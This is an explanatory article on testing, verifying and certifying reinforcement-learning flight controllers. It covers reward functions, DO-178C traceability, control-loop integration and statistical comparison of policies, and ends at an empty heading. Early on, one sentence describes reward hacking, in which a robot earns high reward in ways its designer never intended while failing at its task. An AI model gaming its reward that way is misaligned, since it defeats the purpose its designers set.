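# Testing and certifying reinforcement-learning controllers in safety-critical real-time systems

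## Reinforcement learning, safety-critical control and certification

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a numerical score for each result, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. Researchers have used it to produce controllers, components that turn sensor readings into commands for a machine, for missile guidance, flight control and motion planning for swarms of vehicles. If a machine carries people, an authority has to judge whether it is safe enough to operate. This judgment is called certification in aviation, and the software standards behind it predate the common use of machine learning in engineering.

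### How a controller learns

Training runs in discrete steps. At each step the controller receives an observation, such as an aircraft's altitude and speed, and selects an action, such as a new setting for a control surface. The environment then moves to its next state and returns a reward, a single number that scores the step. The environment is everything the controller cannot change at will, which for an aircraft includes the airframe, motors and sensors as well as the air. The steps repeat until the run, called an episode, ends in success, failure or a time limit.

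A policy is the trained mapping from what the controller observes to the action it commands. The state is the true condition of the vehicle and its surroundings, while the observation is the sensors' noisy, incomplete measurement of it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, distinguishes the two and describes how each observation updates an internal state, from which the policy picks the next action. A sound policy can therefore still issue a bad command if the altimeter is faulty.

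A reward rates the action taken but does not show which action would have been right. This makes reinforcement learning attractive for control, because nobody has to work out the correct command for every situation in advance. It also makes the controller's behaviour depend heavily on the reward function, the formula that calculates the reward. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) describes reward hacking, in which a robot collects a high reward in a way its designer never intended, often while failing at its task.

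Training aims to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a run, often with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 39% of an equal reward one step ahead. With $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts at all. Two runs of the same policy seldom give the same return, because winds and starting conditions differ, so the objective is an expected value, the average over all the runs that the policy would produce:

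$$J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is one complete run, $T$ is its last step, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy. Such an average can be high even if a small share of runs end in a crash.

The subscript $\theta$ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It multiplies the observation by weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer, until the last layer yields (in the common case of a fixed menu of actions) a probability for each one. Designers usually start from random weights, so the early commands are close to arbitrary. Policy gradient methods, one family of training algorithms, improve the weights by repeating a single kind of update. In the version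 that *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) describes, the algorithm in effect averages the following step over many runs:

$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta + \alpha \sum_{t} G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction to move the weights to make the action $a_t$ more probable in the situation $s_t$. The algorithm multiplies this by $G_t$, the return credited to that action, and by $\alpha$, a small number that sets the step size. A positive return raises the action's probability and a negative one lowers it.

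After training, the policy exists only as the final values of the weights. No line of the program contains a rule such as "level out below 5 km", even if the vehicle reliably does so. A learned controller is a control component whose policy was trained in this way. Unless stated otherwise, its developers freeze the weights before use, so the weights do not change in service.

### Safety-critical and real-time systems

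*Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning via Robustness Testing and Explainable AI*, a 2022 conference paper by Raz, Nolan and colleagues, describes a controller trained to bring down an unpowered passenger vehicle in an emergency. The simulated vehicle starts at an altitude of 30 km, travelling at 3 km/s, and must descend to 3 km as quickly as possible. Once a second, the network receives the elapsed time, altitude, velocity and flight path angle, which is the angle between the vehicle's path and the horizontal. It then picks one of 11 angles of attack, from −20° to 20° in steps of 4°, and the vehicle holds that angle until the next second. The angle of attack is the angle at which the vehicle meets the oncoming air, and it sets both lift and drag. The reward consists of a small penalty for every second spent above the target altitude and a final bonus for arriving quickly and nearly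 level. The trained controller completed the nominal descent before the researchers introduced disturbances.

A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people or do comparably grave damage. The descent vehicle would qualify by any definition. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026), which concerns a similar class of vehicle, identifies two obstacles to using reinforcement learning under tight aerodynamic, thermal and actuator limits: the danger of exploration, in which the program tries actions whose effects it does not yet know, and the difficulty of expressing a safety requirement purely as a reward. Training in simulation and freezing the weights largely removes the first obstacle, but the resulting policy still reflects any omissions in the reward function.

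A real-time system must deliver each answer before a deadline, and a correct answer that arrives late counts as a failure. In the descent vehicle the interval is one second, during which the vehicle covers about 3 km at its starting speed, so a command that arrives a full interval late is based on where the vehicle was about 3 km earlier. Because one slow calculation at the wrong moment can cause a failure, designers need to know the worst-case execution time, which is the longest time a computation can take on a given processor, and not just the average.

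Raz and colleagues point out that an exact optimal trajectory for a sudden manoeuvre is unlikely to be available in time, whereas a trained neural network needs little computation in flight because the heavy computation happens beforehand on the ground. The network can then compute a new command from the vehicle's actual state at every step, instead of following a plan made at the start. They describe this as strong potential for real-time use. "Potential" is a fair word, because their simulation ran in Python and a controller has to meet its deadlines on the flight computer.

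### Verification, validation and certification

Verification means checking that a component or system meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that the requirements and the finished system serve the intended use in its real setting. For the descent vehicle, Raz and colleagues accept a trajectory if it reaches 3 km with a flight path angle within 5° of level. Checking a trajectory against those two criteria is verification. Validation would include checking whether 3 km is low enough for the emergency, whether a mountain might be in the way, and whether passengers can bear the loads of a minimum-time descent.

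Writers do not always use the words this way. Raz and colleagues use "validation" for comparing the network's trajectory with a known optimal one, and machine-learning practitioners often use it for a score on data held back from training. Either can be useful without showing that a system suits its purpose.

Test and evaluation means running a system under planned conditions and judging from the results whether it is fit for use. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Air Force, defines testing as collecting data, and evaluation as analysing them and comparing expected with actual performance to inform a decision. The Air Force has traditionally done this in two separate phases. Developmental testing checks technical specifications and safety of flight. Operational testing then has representative personnel use the system, under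 conditions as close as possible to real use, to see whether it can accomplish its mission. A system that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing.

The National Academies conclude that this clean separation does not hold for AI. Deployed models will encounter conditions absent from their training data, so developers will want to retrain them, and each retrained model must be tested again. The problem is slightly different for a frozen controller, whose weights do not change during operation. Each improvement to the weights still produces a new version, and evidence about the old version does not automatically apply to the new one.

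Certification is an authority's formal finding that a particular system meets predetermined requirements within a stated operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the system is claimed to be safe. This envelope is also called an operational design domain in aviation and automotive texts. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft under procedures set out in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. The FAA issues type certificates for aircraft, engines and propellers, so neither a training algorithm nor a policy by itself can receive one.

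The applicant must meet the requirements in force on the date of application. If those requirements do not adequately cover a novel or unusual design feature, the FAA prescribes special conditions, which must establish a level of safety equivalent to the existing rules. The applicant must show compliance, disclose how it did so and certify the result in writing. The FAA then examines the design and makes its own finding. Even if the design meets every listed requirement, the FAA must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category.

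Flight testing forms part of the evidence. For most powered aircraft, reliability tests include at least 150 hours of operation, or 300 hours if the aircraft has a type of turbine engine not previously used in a certificated aircraft. The certificate includes the operating limitations as well as the design, so it approves the aircraft only for use within those limits.

Two features of this procedure matter for learned controllers. First, outperforming another design is not grounds for issuing a certificate. Second, after showing that an aircraft conforms to the design, the applicant may not change it or any part of it before presenting it for an FAA test, unless the FAA authorises the change. Retraining a network changes its weights and so, on a plain reading, changes the product.

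### Tracing software to its requirements

For airborne software, the standard route through this procedure is DO-178C, a document from the American standards body RTCA that its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as one acceptable means of compliance but does not require it. An applicant who chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects. The matching text from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, explains that the guidance consists of objectives, activities that satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been satisfied.

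The number of DO-178C objectives that apply to software depends on how severe the effects of its failure could be. The standard has five software levels, from Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Software gets its level from the safety assessment of the whole system.

The central discipline is traceability. Developers refine high-level requirements into low-level requirements, which *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains as detailed enough for a programmer to write the source code with no further information. For example, a high-level requirement for a conventional descent controller might be that it shall never command a negative angle of attack below 5 km. A low-level requirement might then be that the controller outputs zero if the altitude is under 5,000 m and the computed angle is below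 zero. A programmer writes this as one branch in the code, and a tester checks that the output is zero for an altitude of 4,900 m and a computed angle of −8°.

A reviewer can follow this chain in both directions. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) states that every line of code must trace to a requirement and every requirement to code. Checking this reveals requirements that were never implemented, as well as code without a requirement, which may do something nobody asked for. DO-178C adds a check on the tests, called structural coverage, in which developers run the tests derived from the requirements and look for code the tests never exercised.

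Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, reviewed the objectives of DO-178C and found that a trained neural network cannot meet those on traceability. A training algorithm sets the weights automatically, and mapping individual weights to particular functions is practically impossible. For example, if a network keeps the angle of attack positive below 5 km, no one can identify which weights are responsible.

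Structural coverage also fails, because a neural network passes it too easily. The code that runs a network is a short sequence of multiplications and additions with hardly any branches, so a single randomly chosen input can execute all of it. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which structural coverage does not measure. Loading the weights as a configuration file does not help, because DO-178C would then require the developer to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider impossible for large networks.

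A neural-network controller can be deterministic once its policy is frozen. If it always commands the action with the highest probability and its arithmetic is reproducible, it will give the same command for the same observation, and a tester can repeat any test. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that traceability assumes deterministic software and that neural networks violate this assumption, but a frozen policy of this kind satisfies it. The paper also quotes a better explanation of the traceability problem from an EASA report on neural networks, which describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". Training makes it likely that the network meets the requirements, but it does not supply a step-by-step derivation that a reviewer could check.

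Dmitriev and colleagues propose a partial workaround that does not depend on the machine-learning rules that standards committees are writing. They treat the finished network as the low-level requirements. The source code is then easy to trace to the network, since it only has to reproduce the network's arithmetic, but traceability now breaks between the network and the high-level requirements. At Level D, the second-lowest level, the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply, so they conclude that a frozen network can comply with the existing standard.

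*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) takes the same approach one level higher, to a Level C system that recognises airport signs. The objectives for low-level requirements do apply at Level C, and the case study relies on tests of the network to show that it complies with the higher-level requirements. This gives testing a large role, which may be reasonable for a sign reader. The descent vehicle is a harder case because a wrong angle of attack could kill everyone on board, which would presumably put its controller at Level A.

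## How a learned controller is connected to the rest of the system

In the descent vehicle, other parts measure altitude and speed for the network and move the control surfaces until the vehicle reaches the angle of attack the network commands. Designers can place a policy at several points in such a chain. Its position determines how much harm a bad output can do and which neighbouring parts must work for a good output to have its intended effect.

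### Setting targets for an inner loop

Conventional flight control usually consists of nested loops. An outer loop compares the vehicle's position with the desired one and calculates a target, such as a tilt angle. A faster inner loop compares the measured angle with the target and adjusts the motors or control surfaces to reduce the difference. A learned policy can replace the outer loop and leave the inner one unchanged. The descent controller, for example, uses a conventional flight control system as its inner loop.

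*Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a real flight with a similar division of labour. In an 8 by 8 by 5 metre indoor arena, a quadcopter (a drone with four rotors) chased a second drone that existed only in simulation. The policy ran on a ground computer, which sent commands by radio 100 times a second to a flight controller on the drone. A motion-capture system measured the drone's position and orientation 200 times a second. The researchers trained the policy in simulation and flew it without further training. They kept the network on the ground for safety and think it could equally run on board. The drone may be able to handle the computation, but outdoors it would have no motion-capture system, so the flight tested the policy only with unusually good position measurements.

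The target that a policy of this kind sets determines how much it can affect. *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (2022) sorts quadcopter policies by what they command. Some command a velocity and leave a conventional controller to work out the tilt and thrust. Others command the total thrust of the rotors and the rate at which the drone turns about each axis. Commanding thrust and turning rates allows much more aggressive manoeuvres, and the inner loop only has to hold the turning rates, which flight controllers already measure at high frequency. Professional human pilots also prefer this kind of command. In both cases the inner loop keeps the drone steady but has no information about walls, so it will carry out a command to fly into one.

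### Commanding the actuators directly

A policy can also bypass the inner loop and directly command the actuators, the motors and servos that move the vehicle. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) reports flights of a small aircraft controlled by such a policy. In one of six attempts to intercept a stationary virtual target, the throttle dropped as soon as the policy took control and returned to full after 0.7 seconds. With direct actuation, a drop like this reaches the motor unless another part of the system intervenes. The flights otherwise resembled the simulation, without high turning rates or erratic control inputs. In three of the six attempts, however, the aircraft passed the target and then turned sharply to bring it back into view.

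Without an inner control loop, the policy depends heavily on how well the simulator modelled the actuators. If a real motor responds more slowly than the simulated one, the policy has to correct for the difference using later observations.

A policy that issues direct commands may still need a conventional controller. *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* discusses a policy that sets the thrust of each rotor but needs a higher-level controller to supply the drone's target attitude (orientation). Learning is therefore in the inner loop and conventional control in the outer loop, the reverse of the usual order. By 2022, no earlier policy in this group had exceeded 4 m/s on a real drone.

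### Tuning the gains of a conventional controller

A gain is a number that sets how strongly a controller reacts to an error. A proportional-derivative controller, for example, multiplies the error by one gain and the error's rate of change by another, then adds the results. Too high a first gain makes a vehicle overshoot its target, and a very high second gain can make it unstable. Engineers often find acceptable values by trial and error.

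Sönmez, Montecchio and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Prediction of PID Controller Gains for Quadrotor UAVs*, trained a policy to adjust such gains during flight. They first tuned a quadcopter by hand. The policy then received 12 numbers, covering the drone's position, its orientation and the errors in both, and adjusted five gains of the inner loop that controls attitude. Each new gain followed the same formula:

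$$k_{\text{new}} = k\,(1 + a\,n)$$

Here $k$ is the hand-tuned gain, $n$ is the policy's output, which the software clips to between −1 and 1, and $a$ is a fixed search rate. If $a$ were 0.2, no gain could move more than 20% from its hand-tuned value, whatever the network computed. In outdoor flights, the adjusted gains gave smaller attitude errors than the hand-tuned ones.

The policy in this arrangement still depends on many other parts of the system, even though it does not command the motors directly. Sönmez and colleagues had to limit the network to 128 × 128 neurons to fit the flight control board's memory. The tool that generates code for the board did not support their reinforcement-learning block, so they extracted the weights and rebuilt the network's arithmetic from ordinary operations. They also had to deal with inaccurate GPS positions, and they trained the policy without wind,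 drag or sensor noise.

Even if each gain stays near a value that worked, some combinations in the range may be unstable, and the drone may become unstable while the gains change. *Online Reinforcement Learning for Safe Gain Scheduling in Nonlinear Quadrotor Control* (2026) addresses the first problem by letting the policy choose only from a table of complete sets of 14 gains, each of which stabilises the drone. It addresses the second by making the policy hold each choice for a minimum time, because rapid switching between two stable controllers can cause instability.

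*Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) uses a simulated 1.5 kg quadcopter to examine what learning contributes. It compares the trained policy with versions that explored at random 10% and 30% of the time, and with a policy that picked entirely at random from the same table. This separates the policy's effect on performance from safety, which should not depend on the policy. If random choices are also safe, a certifier can worry less about the network's weights, but still has to check whether the table is right for the real drone, including its mass and motors.

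### Deciding when a backup takes over

A learned policy can also choose which controller flies the aircraft rather than issue flight commands itself. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) starts from a drone autopilot that would be too expensive to verify formally. The paper adds a learned component that monitors the autopilot's inputs and outputs and hands control to a verified recovery controller when it detects danger. This component is a form of safety filter, a separate mechanism that checks a controller's commands while it runs and replaces unsafe ones.

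This policy controls only when the drone switches to the recovery controller. Switching too late may leave the drone in a state from which no controller can recover it, while switching unnecessarily ruins the mission, because recovery controllers are designed for safety and usually disrupt whatever the drone was doing. In experiments by Lazarus and colleagues, the learned policy outperformed a hand-written switching rule.

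Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to make the same kind of decision on aircraft models, aiming to keep the experimental controller in charge for as long as safety allows. They combine learning with calculations of which states the aircraft could reach, and claim that this guarantees safety. In both designs, the policy depends on a backup that can recover from the state in which it takes over. The policy may also depend on the same sensors as the autopilot, in which case one faulty altimeter could give both the wrong altitude.

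### Following one command through the loop

In the descent vehicle, each command would pass through a sensor, a state estimate, the policy, the flight control system and a control surface, and an error can enter at any handover between them.

If the altimeter reads 12 km when the vehicle is at 10 km, the only immediate effect is that the network may pick a different angle. A gust that lifts the vehicle by 2 km changes the flight itself as well as the reading. Raz and colleagues found that changing the true starting altitude affected the descent more than falsifying the altitude reading for part of it, and they attribute the discrepancy to this difference between a real change in altitude and a false reading. A test programme therefore needs both kinds of disturbance.

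Next, software combines several sensor readings into a state estimate, which includes altitude, velocity and flight path angle. Smoothing the readings removes noise but makes the estimate lag behind the vehicle. The estimate can also arrive in the wrong units or at the wrong rate. In early flight tests of the fixed-wing interceptor, telemetry arrived 10 to 20 times a second, while *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* gives the training rate as 40 to 50 times a second. The policy therefore received new information two to five times less often than in training, even if every value was correct.

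The policy then picks one of its fixed angles. A small error in the estimate may not change the choice, because the same angle still has the highest probability, but close to a switching point it can have a large effect. In one trajectory that Raz and colleagues examined, the command jumped from 0° to 20° between consecutive data points. An altitude error at that moment could make the jump come early or late.

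The flight control system receives the commanded angle, α, and calculates how far to move the control surfaces. Raz and colleagues point out that it will achieve this angle only within some tolerance, µ, so the vehicle flies at α ± µ. In training, µ was zero, so the policy learned what happens at exactly 8° or exactly 12°. If µ is 3° in the real system, a command of 8° could produce an angle of 11°, which is closer to the 12° the policy rejected than to the 8° it chose.

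Finally, an actuator moves the control surface. It has a maximum speed, so it cannot make a 20° jump instantly, and its accuracy may vary with conditions. Raz and colleagues note that very high or very low temperatures may increase this variation, which means µ depends on the flight and is not constant.

The movement changes the vehicle's path, the sensors measure the new path, and the loop starts again. Repeating the loop lets the policy correct earlier errors, but it can also make them worse. If the vehicle responds slowly, the next observation may show little change, and the policy may command a larger angle just as the first one takes effect.

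### Requirements in both directions

Systems engineers normally divide a requirement on the whole vehicle into requirements on its parts. With a learned controller, they also have to derive requirements on the neighbouring parts from the controller itself. They can't tell from the weights how much error the policy tolerates, so they have to measure it after training and use the result to set those requirements.

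In simulation, the descent controller still reached its target with random angle errors of up to ±2°, but some runs failed with errors of up to ±4°. The flight control system must therefore keep angle errors within about ±2°, unless further tests justify a limit between 2° and 4°. Likewise, the controller's measured tolerance for altitude errors becomes a requirement on the altimeter and the software that estimates altitude. Raz and colleagues present setting such requirements as one of the main uses of their tests.

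If the actuator supplier can guarantee only ±3°, the policy has to tolerate errors of that size. Developers can retrain it with those errors included, but they then have to repeat the measurements, because the policy's tolerance for altitude errors may have changed. Raz and colleagues recommend including known variations in training as far as possible, but warn that training becomes less effective as the number of variations grows.

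Tests establish a tolerance only for the kinds and combinations of error they include, which matters when engineers turn that tolerance into a specification. Raz and colleagues drew the angle errors at random, so errors in opposite directions could partly cancel over a descent. Their tests do not cover a misaligned actuator that always delivers 2° too much, even though it would satisfy a specification of ±2°. Raz and colleagues also disturbed the commands and the observations in separate test cases, so the ±2° applies to a vehicle with perfect sensors. If the altimeter's error is also at its allowed limit, the descent may fail even though both parts meet their specifications. Engineers therefore need to test the errors together before they divide the allowance between suppliers.

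Pomales, Morris-King and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Evaluation and Testing of AI-Enabled Systems in the DoD*, propose tracking these requirements in a system model, a set of linked diagrams that describes the whole system in a standard notation. They added a learned planner to a model of an autonomous ground vehicle with lidar, radar, cameras and GPS. One type of diagram shows every input and output between the planner and the conventional parts. Another sets limits on acceptable outputs, which an automated test can check. The proposal is sensible, but the team had not yet measured how much it helps testers.

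Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, likewise evaluate a model as one component of a larger system. They treat each data flow into and out of the model, including preprocessing, as an interface that testers can probe. For the descent vehicle, that would include the software that scales altitude and speed for the network. An error in that software would affect every command without changing the network's weights.

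### Why component results may not carry over

Staged testing saves work by relying on what Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, call composability. This is the assumption that evidence about a component remains informative after integration, so that tests of the assembled system can concentrate on the interactions between parts instead of repeating earlier work. It rests on two conditions:

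1. The component's behaviour in tests must remain a reliable guide to its behaviour inside the system, so that any departures are bounded and engineers can trace them to the integration.
2. Engineers must be able to work out the system's behaviour from the behaviour of the components and their specified interactions.

Richard and colleagues argue that both conditions fail when several AI agents exchange outputs generated while running, because nobody fixed the content of those exchanges in advance. A frozen flight controller is more likely to meet the conditions, because its designers fix the format and timing of its inputs and outputs before training. The second condition can still fail, because such a specification does not capture how a slow actuator and a policy that issues new commands before the actuator has responded affect each other over a whole descent.

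The first condition is more likely to fail for a frozen controller. Its component tests use simulated inputs, whereas in the vehicle its inputs come from real sensors and depend on how the actuators carried out its earlier commands. Departures from this condition can also be hard to trace. When early attempts with the fixed-wing interceptor failed, the researchers could not tell whether the controller had transferred badly from simulation or the perception system had located the target poorly. Later flights used a virtual target with a known position and succeeded, so the researchers concluded that the controller had transferred. Those flights did not test how well the controller works with real perception.

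### Test levels and test harnesses

*Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) divides testing into three levels. Testers examine the trained model by itself at the component level, then together with the conventional parts at the integration and deployment level. After deployment, they check that the system still performs as intended. Pomales and colleagues similarly recommend testing each AI component alone and with the wider system.

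Integration often changes the network itself. Developers may convert it to another software format or quantise it, which means storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory. Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that guarantees established for the original may not hold for the converted version, which can be less accurate, less robust and sometimes slower. The quadcopter team also converted its network when it rebuilt it. Sönmez and colleagues state that the rebuilt network reproduces the original's outputs exactly, and testers can easily check this by giving both networks the same observations and comparing the outputs.

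After deployment, the main concern is drift, a change in the data that the model receives or in what those data mean. Freezing the weights does not prevent drift, because an ageing altimeter or a worn actuator can still take the controller outside the conditions it was tested in. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that drift detection tools tend to raise many false alarms, and that much of the research on them concerns classification, not control. They also found far less published work on integration and post-deployment testing, the two levels where the interface errors appear, than on component testing.

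One of these researchers, Tyler Cody of Virginia Tech, argues that the usual order of testing contributes to the problem. Systems engineers often draw development as a V. They divide the system into ever smaller parts down the left side, then assemble and test those parts up the right side. Cody argues in *Enabling SE for AI with Test and Evaluation Harnesses for Learning Systems* that a high score on held-out data, at the bottom of the V, is weak evidence that the assembled system will achieve the outcome its users need. Developers who stop testing there assume that a component that meets its own requirements will also serve the system.

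Cody proposes test harnesses that span these levels. Each harness bases its evaluation on the combined state of the learned component, its subsystem, the whole system and the surrounding environment. For the descent vehicle, it could record the angle the network chose, the angle the flight control system delivered, the true and measured altitude, and the air density, all timed by a common clock. After a failed descent, engineers could then see whether the altimeter was wrong, the actuator was late, or the policy chose a bad angle despite accurate inputs. Cody expects this to flatten the V, because developers could judge early versions of a component by their effect on the system.

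The idea still needs standard designs, which Cody leaves to further studies. *On Extending the Automatic Test Markup Language (ATML) for Machine Learning* (Cody, Li and Beling, 2024) addresses how test equipment should exchange the records. ATML is a standard format, used mostly for electronics, that describes a test, the unit under test, the test station and the results. Cody and colleagues wrote sample descriptions of machine-learning tests in ATML and concluded that small extensions might suffice. The main gap they found is that ATML has no built-in way to refer to a dataset, so they added an identifier for one.

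An identifier works well for an image classifier because the classifier can process the same stored pictures in every test. But a controller's commands change what it observes next, so a recording of one descent cannot show what would have happened after a different command. To make a controller's test repeatable, the record would also have to identify the simulator or vehicle, its settings, the starting conditions and every disturbance the testers introduced.

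## Comparing policies by their reward, and why certification needs more

Researchers usually judge a trained policy by comparing its return with that of other policies. They train several candidates, run each through many simulated episodes with random starting conditions, and average the returns. They then use a statistical test to check whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain.

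One such test is analysis of variance, which compares the differences between policies with the differences between runs of the same policy. Raz and colleagues cite an example from *Human-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Fault Recovery Using Contextual Gaussian Processes* (McGuire, Furlong and colleagues, 2021). A robot that develops a fault must pick one person from a group of assistants to get it working again, and the assistants' performance changes over time. McGuire and colleagues compared the total reward earned by different ways of choosing the assistant.

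Another common method is to put a confidence interval around each policy's mean return:

$$\bar{M} \pm t\,\frac{\hat{\sigma}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar{M}$ is the mean return over $n$ runs, $\hat{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of those returns, and $t$ is a multiplier, close to 2 for a 95% interval with many runs. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean. Quadrupling the number of runs roughly halves the width of the interval.

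These comparisons are useful for choosing a training algorithm or narrowing the candidates. They apply the same measure to every candidate and require no theory of how the network works. Raz and colleagues call them "valid and necessary", but say that none is enough to characterise performance at or beyond the edge of the conditions used in training.

### The statistics of few training runs

The initial weights and the actions tried during training vary randomly from run to run, so the same algorithm with the same settings can produce a good policy in one run and a useless one in another. A fair comparison of algorithms therefore needs many training runs, which take a lot of computation.

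In 2021, most results on one popular set of Atari video games came from three or five runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) tested how reliable such results were. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 games, then repeatedly drew small samples from those runs to see what a team with less computing time would have reported. The median score across games, the usual headline figure, needed 50 to 100 runs to become reliable. Even with 100 runs, comparing an algorithm with itself could show a difference of 20%.

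An algorithm's ranking could also depend on the scoring rule. One algorithm led a rival because its results were scored with a rule similar to reporting the best score reached at any point in training, while others reported the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues applied the same rule to the rival, the rival's score was far higher.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommended two ways to draw more reliable conclusions from a handful of runs. The interquartile mean drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Bootstrap confidence intervals are calculated by resampling the existing runs thousands of times. Both methods became widely used.

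The interquartile mean leaves out the bottom quarter of results, which can include the failures. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the DQN algorithm. On a simple navigation task, about 5% of DQN training runs produced very poor policies. A researcher who trains ten policies has a 60% chance of seeing none of these, and will then overestimate the average and underestimate the variation. On another task, a few of the policies learned to jump off a cliff at the start of every episode. Patterson and colleagues accept the interquartile mean for summarising many games of very different difficulty, but object to using it to discard results like these.

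One suggested way to show variation between policies is a tolerance interval, a range that contains the performance of a stated share of the policies an algorithm produces, say 90%, with a stated confidence. As runs accumulate, a confidence interval around the mean narrows towards zero width, whereas a tolerance interval approaches the actual spread of performance across policies.

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured that spread on a larger scale by training each of two algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. In one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of runs with the PPO algorithm failed. The usual band of one standard deviation around the mean did not reach the failed runs, so someone reading a chart of the mean and band would not know about them.

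Tanaka and Mahmood propose reporting the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile scores as a share of the possible range. The choice of measure can change which algorithm looks best. In their comparison of four algorithms, TD-MPC2 had a slightly higher mean score than its predecessor TD-MPC (40.0% against 39.2% of the maximum), but a wider gap (18% against 12%). A developer who can do only a few training runs might reasonably choose TD-MPC.

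### Variation between runs of one policy

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, separate variation between training runs from variation between repeated runs of one fixed policy. For both, they measure the spread of results and the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average result over the worst share of runs, such as the worst 5%. In their experiments on simulated robots and Atari games, the algorithms with the best median return were not always the most reliable. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies CVaR to repeated runs of each trained policy.

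Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, concentrate on the fixed policy. They call its ability to perform similarly from run to run policy reproducibility, and propose ranking policies by a lower confidence bound:

$$\text{LCB}(\pi) = P_\pi - \alpha\,\sigma_\pi$$

$P_\pi$ is the policy's mean return, and $\sigma_\pi$ is the spread of its returns, measured by the median absolute deviation (the median distance of the returns from their own median). The user chooses $\alpha$, the weight on consistency, and $\alpha = 0$ gives the ordinary mean.

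They trained policies for two simulated robots with several algorithms, repeated the training ten times and ran each final policy 256 times. On a four-legged robot with random starting positions, policies from the SAC algorithm had a mean return of 7,269, against 5,306 for evolution strategies, which try random changes to a policy's weights and move towards the better ones. With $\alpha = 2{,}000$ the order reversed, to 3,646 against 4,627. Such a large $\alpha$ was needed because the typical deviation was only 1.7 points for SAC and 0.3 for evolution strategies. With a modest $\alpha$, SAC would have stayed well ahead. Users can choose $\alpha$ to reflect how much they value consistency, but the bound provides no standard for how much consistency is enough.

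### Choosing among candidates with a small test set

Training also produces many candidate policies, and developers may not have time to test each one in every condition. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, 2023) presents RPOSST, a method that picks a few test cases from a large pool. It starts with a table showing how a sample of existing policies performed in every test case, then chooses and weights a few cases so that the weighted score comes close to the score from the full pool.

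The method treats this selection as a game between two players. The first proposes a small test, and the second looks for the existing policies and the weightings of the full pool for which that test gives the most misleading score. The first player then adjusts the test's weights. After many rounds, the test is accurate even for policies that are hard to assess. This accuracy is mathematically guaranteed, but the guarantee extends to future policies only if the sample of existing policies covers the range that developers will later produce.

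Morrill and colleagues tried RPOSST on one-on-one races in the driving simulator Gran Turismo 7. RPOSST reduced a pool of 46 test cases, each a race against a different opponent, to two. One opponent won about half its races, which separated the stronger candidates from the weaker ones. The other was a weak driver that the best candidates almost always beat and only the worst lost to. These two races identified the same top three policies as all 46. However, every method the researchers tried made larger errors when they also penalised collisions, which is a concern for safety work because collisions matter more there than who wins.

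RPOSST's guarantee limits the error relative to the full pool but does not show that the pool is adequate. If the pool has no wet track, the small test cannot measure how a policy drives on one.

### An example with two policies

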